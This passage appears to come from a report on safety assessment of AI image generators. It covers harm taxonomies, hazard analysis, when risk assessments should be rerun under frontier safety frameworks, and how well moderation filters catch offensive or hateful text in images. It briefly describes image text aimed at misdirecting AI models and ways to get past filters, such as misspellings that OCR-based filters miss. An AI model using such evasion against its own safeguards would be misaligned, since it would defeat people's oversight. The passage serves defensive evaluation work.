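The taxonomy in *FVH-Bench* suits readable text much better because it starts with an image's function. Zhu and colleagues distinguish images that help someone act, fabricate evidence, simulate an interface, borrow an institution's authority, or package harmful content persuasively. They cross these functions with ten subjects, including financial fraud, identity forgery and medical misinformation. Most of the seven harm surfaces fit in that grid, but it has no separate function category for text aimed at software.

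Eleven image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, refused an average of only 2.45 percent of the 669 prompts in *FVH-Bench*, a weakness that didn't show up under older harm categories. *FVH-Bench* appeared in October 2026, 19 months after OpenAI released 4o image generation, so developers who waited for a good public list of harms would have released several models without one.

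### Hazard analysis, outside testers and older tools

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have their own methods for listing what can go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with a system's functions and ask how each could fail, why, and with what result. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the losses people want to avoid, map who controls what, and look for actions that would be unsafe to omit, get wrong or take at the wrong time.

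In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on an image generator for artists. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such models. They then applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with its filters, and using the finished product. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, so all six took roughly 60 to 72 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews.

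The analyses found both known problems, such as sexual images of people who had not consented, and problems that Rismani and colleagues had not seen discussed. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign-language captions from the training data might also delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA also identified failures between teams. In one scenario, the responsible-AI team tells the product team too late which filters it needs, so a coverage gap can remain even after the harm has been listed.

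The two methods differ, though, in how they handle a missing category. In the stage that combined the generator with its filters, Rismani and colleagues assumed one filter for adult content in prompts and another for adult content in images. The FMEA worksheet then covers the ways those filters could fail. It has no natural place for a forgery filter that nobody planned, because it lists only functions already in the design.

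STPA can find a safety gap like this if the analyst starts with the right losses. Rismani and colleagues took theirs from artists and developers, and covered losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. That list suited a demonstration about art, but it leaves out the employer who reimburses a fake receipt. Before starting the analysis, a developer should therefore ask who relies on the genuine version of the output, and add those people's losses.

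Outside red teams can bring knowledge that the developer lacks, but their instructions limit what they find. For 4o image generation, OpenAI first tested the model internally to choose where to focus, then asked outside testers to explore the topics it had prioritised. This directs limited effort towards known dangers, but it also makes testers likely to miss the harms the company missed. Chomnalez and Rubinson, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, brought their own list. They were well equipped to find fake news broadcasts but had no particular reason to try expense receipts. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by assigning topics to most testers and giving the rest only a description of the new capability.

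How criminals misuse older tools is the best evidence of what they want. Wu and colleagues report that digital forgeries made up 57.46 percent of the document fraud that Entrust, an identity-verification company, detected in customer checks between September 2023 and August 2024. Image generators could not yet render full pages reliably, so most of these forgeries probably came from photo editors and similar software. The figure covers only one company's customers and leaves out undetected fraud, but it shows that demand for forged documents existed before image generators could meet it.

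Records of past misuse are a poor guide to harms that used to require skill. Few people could make a convincing fake notice in a photo editor within a minute, so these records would underestimate how many might do so once they only had to type a sentence. The records also contain little about text aimed at AI models, because these models were not widely used to read images until recently.

### When to stop listing

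A serious objection to listing harms is that the list never ends, because a developer can always think of one more forged document. The list may still omit the harm that eventually occurs.

The list can end when a new entry would need no new rule, filter or test. Fake restaurant receipts and fake hotel receipts can share an entry, because the same policy and the same kind of test cover both. A fake passport needs its own entry, because different people inspect it and the consequences are worse. A broad list can still be manageable. Zhu and colleagues' grid, for example, has five functions and ten subjects, which give at most 50 combinations.

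Unexpected harms are harder to deal with. In three of Chomnalez and Rubinson's 30 tests, Nano Banana Pro made the falsehood more convincing by adding unrequested details. When asked to show a company's chief executive posting an inflammatory message, it supplied the executive's real name, which was not in the prompt. Someone thinking only about spelling might not have foreseen this, because it came from combining readable text with knowledge of the world.

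Some combinations are predictable, however. Wu and colleagues discuss text rendering alongside realism, consistent faces and objects, step-by-step editing, web search and low cost. Pairing text with each of the other five adds only five lines to the list, and someone writing the line for web search would likely have asked what facts the model might look up and add to a lie.

The objection is also weaker for readable text than for a truly new ability. Google researchers had warned of fake signs in 2022, and OpenAI had considered forged documents and weapons diagrams in 2023. By the end of 2024, other researchers had described hateful combinations of words and pictures, and image text that misdirects AI models. At least five of the seven harm surfaces had therefore been described in print before March 2025, but nobody had the job of collecting them.

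### Ranking the entries

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) includes a simple way to rank a list of possible failures. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurring, and likelihood of escaping detection, then multiply the three scores. For a new capability, a developer can replace the second score with one for how easily an ordinary user could get a usable result, and the third with one for how little evidence there is that an existing safeguard works.

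The scores below are illustrative judgements for a hosted image generator with the abilities of early 2025.

| Harm surface | Severity | Ease | Lack of cover | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged records | 6 | 8 | 8 | 384 |
| False notices and headlines | 6 | 8 | 7 | 336 |
| Text aimed at software | 6 | 6 | 9 | 324 |
| Counterfeit branding | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 |
| Hateful combinations | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |
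| Dangerous instructions | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Offensive words | 4 | 9 | 3 | 108 |

Small differences in the product are not meaningful. If another analyst gave text aimed at software a 7 for ease, its product would rise to 378 and it would rank above false notices. The ranking can be used to separate the top of the list from the bottom, but not to order adjacent harms. Wu and colleagues decline to combine their risks into a single score because public sources lack the common tests and reliable weights this would require.

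Multiplying the scores also ranks the worst harm, dangerous instructions, second to last, because accurate instructions were hard to produce and some safeguards already existed. A mistake there could kill people, while a false expense claim might cost an employer the price of a meal. The developer should therefore test every entry with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its rank, and use the ranking only for the rest.

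People who know the field, such as fraud investigators or doctors, usually have to judge how severe each harm is. Published benchmarks help little because, according to *InGuard* (2026), they record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how severe they are.

Ease can be measured by rating how well generated images serve a harmful purpose. Zhu and colleagues had three AI models do this on a scale from 1 to 5. Persuasive material averaged 4.09 and fabricated evidence 3.57, the lowest of the five functions. A fake poster may therefore be easier to make well than a fake record, though the record could still rank higher if it causes more damage. Of the aspects of image quality studied, the quality of text and data was most closely associated with how fully an image realised the requested harm. This supports scoring ease again when a model's spelling improves.

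Developers are most likely to misjudge the score for lack of cover, because a named category can look like a working filter. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* warns that categories and filters do not match one to one. For instance, the service can return a score for "Health" but does not block images based on that score. An entry should get a low score for lack of cover only after someone has tested a safeguard on that kind of output.

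All three scores need a date because generators can improve greatly within a year. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's generators went from struggling with full pages of English text to rendering them almost perfectly. A forged two-page contract that deserved a 3 for ease at the start of that period would deserve a 9 at the end, even with the same filters.

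## Deciding which risk assessments to run again

A developer preparing a new image generator usually has risk assessments for the previous generator or for the language model behind it. Repeating all of them takes experts and time away from the new risks, but if the developer repeats none, it releases the new model based on tests of an old one. The developer therefore has to decide which assessments the new capability makes outdated.

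### What makes an assessment stale

A risk assessment goes out of date when a new capability removes or casts doubt on one of the reasons for its conclusion. In 2023, for example, OpenAI gave three reasons for concluding that weapons diagrams from DALL·E 3 posed minimal risk. Better text rendering affects each reason differently.

| Reason given in 2023 | After text rendering improves |
|---|---|
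| The pictures were inaccurate | Test again, because this was a limit of the old model |
| The system refused some requests | Test again, because the refusals have not faced pages of readable instructions |
| An attacker would also need materials and equipment | Still holds |

OpenAI did not argue that the need for materials was enough by itself, so the conclusion needs new evidence even though that reason still holds. Some other assessments do not need to be run again. For example, in 2025 OpenAI measured how often 4o image generation drew men when asked for people such as doctors. Spelling does not affect that result, although new training data might.

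It also helps to separate capability assessments, which estimate what the model could help someone do without safeguards, from safeguard assessments, which estimate how well the filters and monitors would stop that person. Suppose a chatbot gains the ability to generate images but no new knowledge of biology. The capability assessment may still be roughly right, but a monitor that checks only typed answers will miss everything in the images.

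### Three decisions about biological risk

OpenAI's published decisions on its image generators show how much such a judgement can change. The company follows a written procedure for its models' most dangerous capabilities. The version in force in early 2025, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

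On March 25, 2025, OpenAI released 4o image generation, which let its GPT-4o model create images. In a footnote to the system card, OpenAI reported that the launch triggered no severe-risk evaluations beyond those it had originally run on GPT-4o. Yet the same card listed rendered text and instructional diagrams among the new risks. OpenAI tested whether the finished system would block illicit instructions, and the system nearly always blocked them. But those tests measured the safeguards, so they couldn't show how useful an image would be to someone who got past them.

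The next published decision came 392 days later, on April 21, 2026, with ChatGPT Images 2.0. In that review, OpenAI's bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the pictures accurate enough to potentially help a novice. By then OpenAI was using a new version of the procedure, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this version, a model counts as "High" in biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI applied safeguards as if Images 2.0 had reached that level, but did not announce that it had.

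The safeguards included the new biology policy for images. To test the monitor that enforces this policy, OpenAI used 772 images from this risk category. OpenAI reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text monitors, but gave neither figure. The sample was large enough to be useful, because a catch rate of 95 percent would have had a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, so measuring it also requires harmless images, and the card doesn't describe any.

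OpenAI dismissed cyber risk from Images 2.0 by arguing that an image model can't create and run code in a way that would allow attacks to scale. This argument is weaker than a test, because a user can have other software read code out of a picture and run it.

Another 140 days later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI released Images 2.5 and tested it for biology and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI adapted existing language-model evaluations so that the model drew its reasoning and answer as an image. Graders marked only the answer, using the original criteria. OpenAI did not publish the scores. Neither version of Images 2.5 reached the High threshold in either field, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards.

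The April and September results come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. The April expert judged whole pictures, including their layout, while the September graders marked only the answer, so a clear diagram beside a wrong answer would have earned nothing. A misspelling could also have spoiled a correct answer, so the September score reflects text rendering as well as knowledge. The September method is easier to repeat, and its scores are easier to compare with those of language models, but it could underestimate how much a good illustration would help a novice.

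Keeping the safeguards was therefore reasonable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements, describes how OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The policy has a drawback if the monitor also blocks biology teachers' diagrams, and the cards include no figure for this. If OpenAI wanted to remove the safeguards, a second expert review of whole pictures would be better evidence than another set of marked answers.

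### Was the first decision a mistake?

The first argument against the March 2025 decision is that it appears to conflict with OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change". In its card for 4o image generation, OpenAI described several new capabilities and warned that they could create risks that previous models could not, so the change is hard to call trivial.

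GPT-4o could now also answer with labelled pictures, which can show how parts fit together more easily than a paragraph can. The raters in *FVH-Bench* found harmful images more effective than text versions of the same content. Evaluations of typed answers might therefore underestimate what the same model could do with a labelled diagram. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing answers given inside pictures, at least for cybersecurity and biology.

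There is also a good case against running the biology assessments again. Three weeks after GPT-4o's image generation launched, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. If GPT-4o did not know enough to help a novice through text, it probably could not help much through images. It also still rendered long text poorly. GPT Image 1, the version for developers, scored only 37.9 on UltraText Bench's longest English prompts.

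We can also infer little about the 2025 model from the expert's 2026 finding, because more than spelling had improved. OpenAI said Images 2.0 had much better knowledge of the world, and its thinking mode could search the web and reason before drawing. Any of these changes could have made the pictures accurate enough to cause concern.

The disagreement is about whether a model's pictures can teach more than a test of its writing would show. They probably cannot for facts and quantities, since a model that gets a fact wrong in writing is unlikely to get it right in a diagram. This is less certain for arrangements of equipment, because the model may have learned something from illustrations it cannot put into words.

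On the published evidence, the decision probably did little harm, but OpenAI did not justify it well. In the footnote, OpenAI says that the rules required no new evaluation, but does not explain why the old results would apply to pictures. A small trial would have taken little work, because the method OpenAI used in September 2026 reuses existing questions and needs only a readable final answer. The 2025 generator could already render short answers.

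The question of biological risk may have been open for less than 392 days. OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, between the two decisions, and may have tested its pictures for biological risk then. If it didn't, the risk may have grown before anyone checked, because that model scored 77.2 on the long English prompts, which was already most of the improvement from 37.9 to 99.4.

### Evidence that would decide it

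OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by running its April 2026 prompts through the March 2025 generator. Experts would grade images from both generators without knowing which model produced each one. OpenAI would have to switch off the safety blocks for this test, as the 2025 framework requires for capability evaluations, and keep the results confidential.

If the experts find none of the older pictures useful to a novice, the earlier model was too weak to matter. If they find some useful, they should compare those pictures with GPT-4o's written answers to the same questions. If the written answers are equally useful, either the original text evaluations understated the danger or the experts are applying a stricter standard. If the written answers are useless, OpenAI missed a risk specific to the new form of output.

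A further test, using no dangerous material, could show which improvement mattered. Each generator would draw a harmless laboratory procedure twice, once without being given the text and once with the correct text in the prompt. A generator that fails both times may be unable to draw the page. One that succeeds only with the supplied text can draw the page but can't produce the correct text itself. If Images 2.0 succeeds without the supplied text only in thinking mode, search and reasoning explain its success.

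These tests would show whether the decision left a hazard unexamined. Only records from before the launch could show whether OpenAI had made the decision carefully. A dated note explaining why pictures would add nothing to GPT-4o's written answers would be strong evidence that it had, even if the explanation later proved wrong.

### What the written rules count as a change

Developers' frameworks differ in what prompts a new assessment, and some are more likely than others to leave a new output medium unassessed. The table compares the two versions of OpenAI's framework with the frameworks of two other companies and the European Union's code for the most advanced general-purpose models.

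| Rules | What prompts a new assessment | Would a new output medium count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A non-trivial capability change, including after effective compute more than doubles or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Only if someone regards it as a capability change |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Among other things, significant new features that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable | Yes, if a severe-risk threshold is plausibly within reach |
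| Google, 2026 | Meaningful new capabilities or better performance that could undermine the earlier justification | Yes, if it could undermine the justification |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A publicly released model significantly more capable than those already analysed | Not by itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier justification no longer holds | Yes, if the change is material |

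The two specific examples in OpenAI's 2023 version, a doubling of effective compute and a breakthrough, concern how a company builds a model. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A company could let an existing model produce pictures without either of these happening, and a reviewer who looked only at the examples would find no reason to run the assessments again.

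OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, 21 days after launching 4o image generation. The new version would have suited that launch better because it lists significant new features among the changes that can make earlier reports inapplicable, along with releasing a model's weights or letting customers retrain it. But the rule applies only to a deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Under this version, OpenAI could still have decided against new tests in March 2025, though it would have had to judge whether the old reports still applied to generated images.

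Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar two-part test for later versions of a model. Reviewers first ask whether the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, then whether this could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. One characteristic they consider is modality, the kind of input or output a model handles. But Google runs these checks after additional training, so connecting an unchanged model to a new tool might not trigger one.

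Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, relies more on a regular schedule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. A model that gained a new output medium but was otherwise no more capable might not be covered until the next regular report. That is much better than having no deadline, but people could use the new feature for months first.

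The EU's rules are the most detailed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the AI Act. Its examples of grounds for a new review include material changes in a model's capabilities, tools, uses or "affordances", roughly what its surroundings allow it to do. Serious incidents and near misses also count, even if they involve only a similar model made by someone else. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market.

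CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the code as requiring the full process before significant updates as well as new releases. The European Commission lets companies reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Companies must also write down in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For an image generator in 2025, one such condition could have been "the model can draw a full page of accurate text", which a product manager could have recognised without being an expert in biology.

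OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the code is slightly narrower. Under the code, a material change in how people use a model may be grounds for review. OpenAI's example is a change in use that materially increases risk, but reviewers may not know whether risk has increased until they have done the review. Both documents also allow a company to skip a six-monthly update. The code's exemption applies if capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances are all unchanged, while OpenAI's mentions only capabilities. OpenAI's wording could therefore exempt a model that has gained a new way of delivering the same knowledge.

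OpenAI's rules may change again. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect future models and the environments they operate in.

Most of these triggers require a full review only if a change might overturn the earlier conclusion, so they depend on someone's quick judgement of whether it might. Google and the EU provide for short preliminary tests, but these help only if they use the new medium. For example, a language benchmark answered in typed text will give the same score before and after the model learns to generate images.

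The rules also deal with extreme harms. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework sets a lower threshold, with examples of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Forged receipts would be unlikely to meet either threshold. False headlines were closer to what OpenAI's 2023 rules covered, since those rules tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version moved persuasion to the company's ordinary policies and monitoring. A developer therefore also needs a trigger for repeating risk assessments that covers everyday misuse.

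### How chemical plants handle change

After serious accidents, chemical engineers learned to review plant modifications. In 1974, workers at a plant in Flixborough, England, removed a leaking reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe. Nobody properly checked whether the whole assembly could withstand the forces on it. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. The plant's chemicals and purpose had not changed, but the earlier safety case did not cover the new pipe.

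Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to follow a procedure called management of change. Before altering the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, a plant must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and decide who can authorise it. Before start-up, the plant must inform and train the affected workers and, if the modification is significant, carry out a safety review. The only general exemption is for a replacement in kind, meaning a part that meets the original design specification.

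Two features of this procedure would suit AI developers. It applies even if nobody expects the plant to become more dangerous, because the review is meant to find out whether it will. It also requires the review before start-up, as the EU code does for deliberate changes to a model. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to review the effects of adding image generation to GPT-4o before launch, although the review might have been short.

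The exemption for replacements in kind is harder to apply to image generators. An engineer can compare a new valve with its specification, but no specification covers everything a retrained image generator might draw. The generator can fit into the same product and still behave differently. The reasons given in the old assessments can partly substitute for a specification. If an assessment relied on a generator's inability to write a full page of text, a new generator that can write one is not a replacement in kind.

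### A trigger rule for image generators

Before release, a developer should reopen an assessment if any of these has changed since its date:

1. **Output medium:** the product can deliver content in a form that the assessment did not test, such as diagrams instead of typed answers.
2. **Audience:** new groups can use the product, or existing users face fewer limits.
3. **Tools:** the model can now search the web, run code, read files or call another model.
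4. **Benchmark scores:** the model has improved at something the assessment assumed it did badly.

A team can reopen an assessment without repeating it. A named person checks each reason behind its conclusion and records whether that reason still holds, with the evidence. The team runs new tests only where a reason no longer holds or nobody knows whether it does. "The model is similar to the last one" should not count as evidence, because a model that is similar overall may still differ in the ability that matters.

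OpenAI's releases allow a rough trial of the rule.

| Release | What would reopen an assessment |
|---|---|
| 4o image generation, March 2025 | Output medium: GPT-4o can now answer in pictures |
| GPT Image 1, April 2025 | Audience: developers can build the generator into their own products |
| GPT Image 1.5, December 2025 | Scores: long English text improves from 37.9 to 77.2 |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Tools and scores: web search arrives, and long English text reaches 99.4 |
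| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Scores: OpenAI reports more accurate infographics |

A rule that calls for a new assessment only when scores rise could have missed the first two changes. GPT-4o's results on written tests need not change when it gains the ability to generate images, and opening a generator to developers does not improve the generator. The trial shows that an earlier review would have been required in March 2025, but it can't show that the review would have found a danger.

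### Testing the rule for false alarms

The rule reopens different assessments at each of these releases, so it is still useful even though it reopens something every time and people learn to ignore constant warnings. Giving developers access, for instance, would affect an assessment that relied on monitoring individual ChatGPT accounts, but not one about the accuracy of diagrams.

Deciding which assessments to run again is harder when the changes are smaller. OpenAI advertised six improvements in Images 2.5: more consistent editing, better infographics, generation from sketches, templates, shared prompts and greater speed. More consistent editing should prompt a rerun of the assessment of forged records, since a forger may want to alter one line of a genuine document. Better infographics should prompt a rerun of the one on dangerous instructions. Templates and greater speed usually don't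 need a review. Shared prompts need a brief one, because a prompt that gets around a filter could spread more easily.

None of the rule's four triggers clearly applies to generation from sketches, because it changes the generator's input but not its output. Yet a user could handwrite a request inside a sketch, and a filter for typed prompts would miss it. The first trigger should therefore also cover new input media whenever an assessment concerns safeguards.

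The fewer changes that matter, the more false alarms there will be. Suppose a company makes 100 changes in a year and five of them make an assessment stale. If the rule catches all five and also responds to 20 percent of the other 95, it produces 24 alarms, of which 19 are false. At two weeks for each full review, the company would spend 48 weeks on them. If reviewers first spend half a day on each alarm reading the reasons in the old assessment, and can dismiss 15 of the false ones, nine full reviews remain. The total would then be about 20 weeks, including 12 working days of reading.

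Those figures are invented, but a company can replace them with its own by recording how often a reopened assessment leads to a new test or safeguard. If a trigger for minor harms leads to neither for a year, the company can narrow it. It should accept many more false alarms for severe harms. A $50,000 review is worth running if it has a 1 percent chance of catching a problem that would cost more than $5 million, and an error about biological weapons could cost far more.

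The rule will also miss some changes, such as when a model improves at something no benchmark measures or criminals find a new use for an old ability. The EU code's triggers for incidents and near misses help in these cases, particularly because they cover similar models. If one company's expert finds that its generator's pictures could help a novice make a dangerous substance, every company with a comparable generator has a reason to reopen its assessment, even if it has changed nothing.

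## Testing the old filters on the new output

When a new capability casts doubt on a filter, a developer can generate images that use the capability and count how many the filter catches. Kumar and colleagues did this for offensive words in images. They posted their study in February 2025 and published a revised version with a different fix in March 2026. Their method is a good starting point for any coverage test, but a developer could easily repeat its weaknesses.

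### How ToxicBench works

ToxicBench, the test set from the study, combines 218 prompt templates with 437 offensive words. One template describes a little panda holding a sign, with a blank for the word on it. The prompts don't disguise the offensive words, so they test whether the filters cover this kind of content rather than whether users can evade them.

To choose the words, Kumar and colleagues started with 2,954 English slurs from public lists. They kept those that scored above 0.9 out of 1 on Detoxify, a free program that rates the toxicity of text. They then used the language model GPT-4 to pair each slur with a harmless word similar in meaning or form. They kept 100 pairs for testing and used the other 337 to train their repair, so the repair couldn't succeed just by memorising the test words.

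This selection makes one result look better than it is. Detoxify flagged every ToxicBench word when it checked the prompts, but the team had already left out the slurs that Detoxify scored lower. A developer can avoid this by having people choose the words before running the filter on them.

### What the filters caught

Kumar and colleagues made pictures with four generators and ran three detectors on them. Two of the detectors, the Multiheaded Detector and the filter shipped with Stable Diffusion, look for unsafe scenes. For the third, they used OCR software to read the words in each picture and Detoxify to rate the words for toxicity.

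| Generator | Multiheaded Detector | Stable Diffusion filter | OCR plus Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 7% | 27% | 50% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |

The scene detectors missed most of the pictures. OCR did much better, especially on images from FLUX, which rendered text most accurately of the four models. It did worst on images from SDXL, which rendered text least accurately.

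Better spelling helps the filters because OCR software passes on any misspellings it finds. If the generator doubles a letter in a slur, Detoxify may receive a string it doesn't recognise and give it a low toxicity score. As with receipts, small gains in accuracy per letter make a large difference over a whole word. An eight-letter word comes out intact 66 percent of the time at 95 percent accuracy per letter, and 92 percent of the time at 99 percent.

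People cope with misspellings much better than software does. In a user study, participants recognised the offensive content in 79 percent of pictures made from ordinary offensive prompts and in 76 percent of those made from misspelled ones. Kumar and colleagues also show pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 whose text Detoxify scored below 0.1, although a person would recognise the insult at once. OCR filtering is therefore weakest on a generator that spells well enough for people to read but not for software. As spelling improves, the filter misses less offensive text, though users can still deliberately ask for misspellings.

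The low figure for SDXL may partly reflect pictures that were too garbled to offend anyone. SDXL probably produced some of these, and if the test counted them as misses, it understated the OCR filter's catch rate. A developer can avoid this by testing the filter only on pictures in which people can recognise the offensive word.

A bigger problem is that the comparison has no figures for false alarms. A filter that flagged every picture with lettering would have scored 100 percent. A developer could measure false alarms by running the same detectors on pictures of the harmless partner words in ToxicBench.

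The choice of OCR software also matters. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński et al., 2025) reports that AI models that read images tend to guess words from the rest of the picture, even when the words aren't there, so it uses simpler OCR software to measure spelling. Some guessing might help a filter recover a misspelled slur, but it might also make the filter find slurs in harmless pictures.

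### Why checking the prompt is not enough

Checking only the prompts can miss offensive images, even though Detoxify caught every test word in them. Some phrases, such as "yellow fever", are offensive only beside certain pictures, and none of the text detectors that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged them. Blocking all such phrases would stop many legitimate requests, and a prompt check can't separate the offensive uses by looking at the picture because it runs before the picture exists.

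OCR doesn't solve this if the filter reads only the words. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a child-safety filter that keeps some of the context. One part lists the objects in the picture, another reads the text, and a language model uses both to decide whether the combination is safe.

The developers tested KidsNanny on 44 images from an existing collection of sexual and harmless pictures, choosing those whose safety depended mainly on the words in them. They compared it with ShieldGemma 2, Google's open image filter. Their recall and precision figures imply the following counts.

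| Filter | Unsafe images caught | Safe images wrongly flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 of 25 | 8 of 19 | 0.12 seconds |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 of 25 | 14 of 19 | 1.14 seconds |

ShieldGemma 2 caught 84 percent of the unsafe images but also flagged 74 percent of the safe ones, so it could barely tell them apart. KidsNanny did better, but it still flagged two in five safe images. It caught all 25 unsafe images, but with a sample that small, its true catch rate could still be about 89 percent.

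ShieldGemma 2's poor result was predictable from its documentation. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), by Google's ShieldGemma team, reports recall of about 90 percent or more for each of its three policies, which cover sexual, dangerous and violent content. Its limitations section lists harm arising from the combination of a picture and overlaid text as outside the detector's scope. A developer who adopted the filter for its recall figures would still have had no coverage for this kind of harm.

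### Other filters, other harms

Two other studies tested widely used moderation tools. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) mainly studies messages hidden in optical illusions, but for comparison it includes 23 images that display hateful messages openly. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged one of them and Google's SafeSearch flagged none. The Stable Diffusion filter caught 65 percent, a higher share than on ToxicBench, perhaps because these images contained little besides the message. GPT-4o, a general AI model that can read images, caught all 23 when asked whether they contained anything hateful, offensive or inappropriate.

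That result favours output filters built on general models, but the accuracy figures count only hateful images, so they don't measure how often these filters flag harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma team found that the smaller GPT-4o mini caught every violent image in the team's own test, but only 40 percent of the images it flagged were violent. A general model that reads slogans perfectly may still flag too many harmless ones.

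Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos measured both kinds of mistake in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). They generated images with five open models, had eight people label a sample of 1,500 for five kinds of harm, and ran three moderation tools on the same sample. The table gives the results for OpenAI's tool.

| Harm | Recall | Precision | Ranking score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
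| Violence | 69% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Sexual content | 30% | 98% | 0.92 |
| Self-harm | 15% | 93% | 0.95 |
| Stereotypes | 8% | 5% | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | 4% | 4% | 0.49 |

The ranking score is the chance that the tool rates a random image with the harm above a random image without it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score helps distinguish a filter whose threshold is too high from one that doesn't cover the harm. OpenAI's tool missed 85 percent of the self-harm images but ranked them very well, so a lower threshold would catch many more. No threshold would help much with hate speech, because the tool could not tell hateful images from the rest. It had no category for hate speech in images, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used its highest score in any category.

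The other two tools failed on hate speech in different ways. Amazon's Rekognition was right every time it flagged an image as hateful, but it caught only 7 percent of the hateful images. ShieldGemma caught 56 percent, but fewer than a quarter of the images it flagged were hateful. Some of the others may have been violent or sexual, so the low precision doesn't necessarily mean the tool blocked harmless pictures.

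These figures cover more than readable text, because the hate speech category also included symbols and scenes. But Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that some of the hateful images that every tool missed contained text. They suggest that misspellings, distorted letters and odd angles may have hidden part of the meaning.

### Three ways of changing the model

Kumar and colleagues also tested three existing methods that alter the generator itself. A useful method has to remove offensive words and leave harmless ones alone.

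The team measured this with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. For example, "card" and "cart" are one apart. Generators often add unrequested text, such as a full page of newsprint when the prompt asks for the word "Newspaper", and the ordinary distance would count all of it as error. The team's version, NGramLD, compares the requested word with short stretches of the text found by OCR and keeps the smallest distance. A good method raises this distance a lot for offensive words and very little for harmless ones.

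**AURA** weakens the parts of a model that respond to toxic language. Its developers designed it for language models, and Kumar and colleagues adapted it to image generators:

1. Run toxic and harmless prompts through the model and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Score each neuron by how well its response separates the toxic prompts from the harmless ones.
3. Turn down the neurons that respond more to toxic prompts, with the best separators turned down most.

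On Stable Diffusion 3, AURA raised the distance by 2.56 letters for offensive words and 2.20 for harmless ones. It mostly made the generator worse at spelling, probably because the neurons that help draw slurs also help draw ordinary words. On FLUX, according to the first version of the study, AURA had almost no effect on either kind of word.

Safe-CLIP retrains CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and that many generators use to encode prompts. Its developers collected 165,000 sets, each containing a safe image, an unsafe image and their captions. They trained CLIP to encode unsafe material as nearly the same numbers as its safe counterpart, while keeping the numbers for safe material close to the originals. A generator using this encoder should then respond to a violent prompt as if the user had asked for something milder.

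Kumar and colleagues report that Safe-CLIP raised the distance by 2.87 for offensive words and 2.65 for harmless ones, and conclude that it damaged both almost equally. However, their table also shows the distance for harmless words falling from 1.70 to 0.95. The columns for the final value and the change appear to be swapped. If so, the distance rose by 1.87 for offensive words and 0.95 for harmless ones, which would mean that Safe-CLIP affected offensive words noticeably more.

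The ordinary Levenshtein distance supports the original conclusion better. It rose by 7.94 for offensive words and 6.60 for harmless ones, and those figures are internally consistent. Safe-CLIP therefore did considerable damage to harmless text, but the published evidence doesn't establish how selective it was.

**ESD** (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains an image generator to avoid a named concept. At each step of image generation, it compares the model's predictions with and without the concept in the prompt. The difference shows which way the concept shifts the image, and training pushes the model in the opposite direction.

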